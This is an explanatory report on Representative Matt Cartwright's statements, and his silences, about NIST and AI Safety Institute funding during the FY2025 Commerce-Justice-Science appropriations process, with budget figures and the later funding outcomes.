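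## What did Cartwright say about NIST and AI safety money for 2025?

Cartwright raised AI safety in May 2024, when Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo came to the CJS subcommittee to defend her budget request for FY2025. He praised her department's work on it and asked what she wanted to spend, but he didn't say whether Congress should provide the money. In June and July he opposed the Republican CJS bill in a press statement, remarks to the subcommittee and signed minority views, none of which mentions AI.

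### What the administration wanted

President Biden requested $1,498.5 million for NIST, $38.5 million more than Congress had provided for FY2024. His STRS request was $975 million, $105 million less than in FY2024. About $223 million of the FY2024 STRS money went to local projects, which presidents don't normally request. If his request included no such projects, NIST's own research programs would have gained about $118 million, or 14 percent.

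Raimondo asked for $30 million for the AI Safety Institute, three times the maximum Congress had allowed for FY2024. She also wanted money for an AI policy lab at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce agency. She told the subcommittee that the country needed to move fast on AI and "at the same time keep a lid on the risks".

Public Knowledge, a technology policy advocacy group, joined more than 80 companies, universities, nonprofits and trade associations in a letter urging Congress to prioritize NIST's request. The letter argued that effective AI governance requires technical standards, test methods and objective ways to evaluate systems, and that NIST had the expertise to develop them. The signers also worried about the FY2024 cuts and about NIST buildings so run-down that researchers had to improvise around them.

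Public Knowledge described the request as $48 million for the STRS account. The whole account must be larger than that, so the figure is presumably the extra money for AI, including the institute's $30 million. Versions of the letter went to both chambers, which gave any member who wanted to defend the money a prepared argument with industry signatories.

### What he asked Raimondo

The House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations for 2025* includes the transcript of the May 8 hearing. In his opening statement, Cartwright listed about ten of the Commerce Department's main responsibilities, from broadband and weather forecasts to the census. He ended by crediting the department with "leading the way on safety and development" for emerging technologies such as AI. He expressed general support for the request, calling all of the department's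 missions critical to American workers and businesses.

Cartwright first asked about export controls, then whether Raimondo worried about hiring and keeping people with enough technical expertise. She said she worried about it constantly. She brought up the AI Safety Institute herself, saying she needed the best scientists available to know what was happening at the cutting edge of AI. The department had just recruited a leading scientist from OpenAI.

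Cartwright then asked, "speaking of AI, what specific investments are you proposing?" Raimondo said the institute would develop standards so that companies would know, for example, what counts as adequate watermarking, which marks content as AI-generated, or adequate red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. She added that Congress would eventually have to legislate on AI.

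He had one more question, which was whether the institute would be part of NIST. Raimondo said yes, and his time ended there.

That question is a little surprising, because two months earlier Cartwright had been one of the four main negotiators of a law that gave the institute its first money, through NIST. He may not have followed that provision closely, but he was probably asking for the audience's benefit, since a few minutes earlier he had stopped to spell out the name of another Commerce agency for people who didn't know its initials.

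The exchange put the institute's purpose on the record, which was useful because few members knew much about the program. Cartwright took no position on whether $30 million was the right amount, and he didn't ask what would happen if the institute received only $10 million again.

Joseph Morelle of New York, another Democrat on the subcommittee, told Raimondo that he appreciated NIST's expected work on detecting fake content and asked how the institute would go about it. He had a specific use for the research, having introduced a bill against sharing AI-generated pornography of real people without their consent. Rosa DeLauro, the full committee's ranking member, focused instead on American investors who finance Chinese work on AI, quantum computing and semiconductors.

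### The Republican bill and NIST's laboratories

Republicans released their FY2025 bill, H.R. 9026, on June 25, 2024, and the subcommittee took it up the next day. By the Democrats' count, it provided $80.5 billion, 2 percent below FY2024, a much smaller overall cut than Republicans had proposed a year earlier. This time the bill also went through the full committee, so it came with a regular report and minority views.

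The amounts in the table below are in millions of dollars and come from the House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2025* (2024). The Bureau of Industry and Security is the Commerce agency that enforces export controls.

| | FY2024 enacted | FY2025 request | FY2025 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST total | 1,460.0 | 1,498.5 | 1,415.0 |
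| STRS | 1,080.0 | 975.0 | 1,003.0 |
| NIST construction | 168.0 | 311.5 | 200.0 |
| NSF | 9,060.0 | 10,183.0 | 9,258.6 |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | 191.0 | 223.4 | 186.7 |

In the summary at the front of their report, Republicans correctly said that they had increased STRS by $28 million above the request, but the amount was still $77 million below the FY2024 level. It also included $245.7 million for "Scientific and Technical Research Projects", which the committee treated as work by outside partners. That left NIST about $757 million for its own programs, which was $100 million, or 12 percent, less than in FY2024, and about $218 million less than Biden had requested if his figure contained no such projects.

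The bill was therefore bad for NIST's laboratories, though this was not clear from the headline numbers. NSF would have done better, gaining $198.6 million, or 2 percent, but its funding would still have been $924 million below the request.

### What the House report said about AI

The committee didn't mention the AI Safety Institute in its instructions to NIST. It neither granted nor refused the $30 million, and it specified no amount for AI. By contrast, the House reports from Cartwright's two years as chair set a minimum increase for NIST's AI work.

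Republicans did support NIST's AI research and measurement under the laws that authorize it, including the one that ordered the AI Risk Management Framework. Their goal was to make the United States "a global leader in AI innovation". They offered up to the requested amount for research on critical and emerging technologies generally.

Some of their instructions were close to the institute's mission. The committee encouraged NIST to continue evaluating, auditing and red-teaming AI systems to improve cybersecurity and biosecurity. It also supported NIST's tools for screening orders of synthetic DNA and similar material, to keep people from using AI to help make dangerous pathogens, and asked that these tools cover pathogens that might cause a pandemic. These instructions addressed catastrophic misuse more directly than anything in the House reports from Cartwright's chairmanship, which partly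 reflects how much the AI debate had changed since 2022.

The committee also encouraged research on detecting AI-generated audio, a narrower version of what Morelle had asked about in May. The report doesn't identify who requested the passage.

The NIST section of the report did not bar the agency from paying for the institute out of its general research money. Republicans named the NIST programs they refused to support, which were its climate change center, greenhouse gas measurements and diversity initiative, and the institute was not among them. NIST could have kept the institute going, but the money would have come out of a shrinking budget for the laboratories.

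### His case against the bill

On the day Republicans released the draft, Cartwright said the cuts would force the FBI to shed thousands of employees and would sharply reduce the number of federal prosecutors (House Appropriations Committee Democrats, *House Republicans Defund Law Enforcement, Make America Less Safe*, 2024). He also objected to cuts to aid for distressed communities, agencies that fight unfair trade, and programs against domestic violence and juvenile delinquency.

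He made the same case at greater length at the markup on June 26. In *Ranking Member Cartwright Statement at the Subcommittee Markup*, Cartwright (2024) told members that he "must oppose" the bill. He objected first to its funding for law enforcement, including the FBI, the Justice Department's National Security Division, gun enforcement and prosecutors, and said a better bill would have "funding levels that make lawbreaking harder". He also objected to its funding for economic development grants, legal aid and the agency that handles job discrimination complaints. He defended NOAA, which faced a cut of more than $600 million, for its weather forecasts, help to ships and climate science. He blamed the cuts on Republican tax breaks for the rich.

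He closed by saying that Congress needed to do much more "in these important areas" as the process moved forward, but he had not mentioned NIST, NSF or AI.

In the minority views they both signed in July, Cartwright and DeLauro objected that the bill would prohibit funding for NIST's climate change center and stop NSF from paying for its global change and clean energy programs. They acknowledged that the Manufacturing Extension Partnership would keep its current funding. They didn't mention the $77 million cut to STRS, the gap between NSF's funding and its request, or AI.

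Other Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee also left AI out of their attacks on the bill. DeLauro's July 9 speech, *Ranking Member DeLauro Statement at the Full Committee Markup* (2024), was mostly about the FBI, guns, women's health and corporate price gouging. The committee Democrats' fact sheet on the bill has sections on law enforcement, families, the economy and women's health, but nothing on NIST, NSF or AI. Cartwright's omission therefore matched his party's message, which he may well have helped write.

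A Democrat could still connect the cuts with AI. On the morning of the subcommittee markup, Raimondo was testifying to a different House panel. Its senior Democrat, Jan Schakowsky of Illinois, listed "trustworthy artificial intelligence" among the department's most important work and warned about what she called Republicans' extreme budget cuts (Schakowsky, 2024, *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*). She mentioned AI only briefly, but Cartwright did not mention it at all that day.

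### Advanced technology for China and Russia

At the markup, Cartwright came closest to discussing AI in one sentence about export controls. He said the bill would weaken the Bureau of Industry and Security's power to keep advanced American technology from strengthening the Russian and Chinese militaries.

The bureau decides which sensitive goods companies may sell abroad, and to whom. Much of its work concerns dual-use technology, products with both civilian and military uses. For example, a company may need a license to export an advanced chip. Developers need large numbers of these chips to train the most capable AI models. The bureau can also put a foreign buyer on its Entity List, which makes American technology much harder for that buyer to obtain.

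Cartwright had already asked Raimondo in May how a requested increase of $32 million and 26 positions would help the bureau respond to China's military modernization. She said that when she thought about national security, she thought of semiconductors, quantum technology and AI model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need to run a copy of it. The money would pay for officers to track down evasion abroad and for better computer systems. "Your request is noted," Cartwright replied.

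The cut he objected to was small. The House bill would have given the bureau $4.3 million, or about 2 percent, less than in FY2024, and $36.7 million less than requested. *Raimondo Defends Commerce Budget on the Hill*, from the trade newsletter WTTL, reports that Raimondo made the same complaint during the markup, warning that the cuts would undermine her department's efforts to stop China from illegally obtaining critical American technology.

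In their report, Republicans directed the bureau to tighten controls by canceling all licenses for sales to Huawei and to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and by extending controls to every technology on a government list of critical and emerging technologies. They also described the bureau's computer systems as dilapidated. Cartwright's criticism was sound, because the committee was giving the bureau considerably more work and slightly less money.

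But export controls are a different policy from AI safety testing, and a member could care much more about one than the other. Export controls are meant to keep powerful technology away from rivals, while the AI Safety Institute was supposed to find out whether AI systems were dangerous no matter who used them, including the American companies that built them.

### Why he may have left AI out

Cartwright never explained the omission, so any reason has to be an inference.

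The size of the sums is not a good explanation. At the markup, Cartwright named cuts of $71 million to legal aid and $35 million to the job discrimination agency. Both were smaller than the $77 million that STRS would have lost, and the second was close to the whole request for the AI Safety Institute.

The way Democrats measured the cuts may have played a part. DeLauro said the bill would "defund" the FBI by nearly $1 billion, which is roughly the gap between the bill and Biden's request. Compared with FY2024, the cut was $368 million. Measured against the request, STRS was $28 million ahead. To show that the laboratories would fall short of the request, Cartwright would have had to subtract the outside projects, an awkward argument to make to appropriators because members of Congress like those projects.

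It probably mattered more that Republicans hadn't attacked AI research. They had praised it, and nobody on the committee proposed closing the AI Safety Institute. In their minority views, Democrats defended NIST only on climate, where Republicans had singled out a program to stop, which was much harder to overlook than a quiet decision not to expand one.

Cartwright was also about four months from an election in his swing district, where crime, jobs and economic aid were safer subjects than watermarking standards. That would explain his emphasis only in part, because he also mentioned the weather service and export controls.

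### After his defeat

Cartwright narrowly lost his seat in November 2024 to Rob Bresnahan, a Republican businessman, and left the House in January 2025. The House never voted on H.R. 9026, and in March 2025 Congress instead passed a continuing resolution for the rest of the fiscal year. It provided roughly $850 million for STRS. Because none of that was for local projects, NIST's own programs stayed close to their FY2024 level, but the resolution did not set aside the $30 million Raimondo had wanted for the AI Safety Institute. Grace Meng of New York succeeded Cartwright as ranking member. At a Commerce hearing that June, Meng (2025), in *Ranking Member Meng Remarks at Fiscal Year 2026 Department of Commerce Budget*, complained that the subcommittee was still waiting for full details of the Trump administration's request.

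President Trump signed the FY2026 CJS law on January 23, 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Advancing American Strength* (2026). The law slightly cut funding for NIST's own research. In June 2026, the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would make the AI Safety Institute, by then renamed CAISI, permanent by law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

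For FY2027, Senate appropriators proposed $414.2 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. That is more than twice the bureau's funding when Cartwright warned about cutting it. Democrats won back the House in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, and Meng is the obvious candidate to chair the CJS subcommittee. Committee Democrats did not elect Cartwright to that post until late January 2021, so their next choice may not be official until after the new Congress meets.
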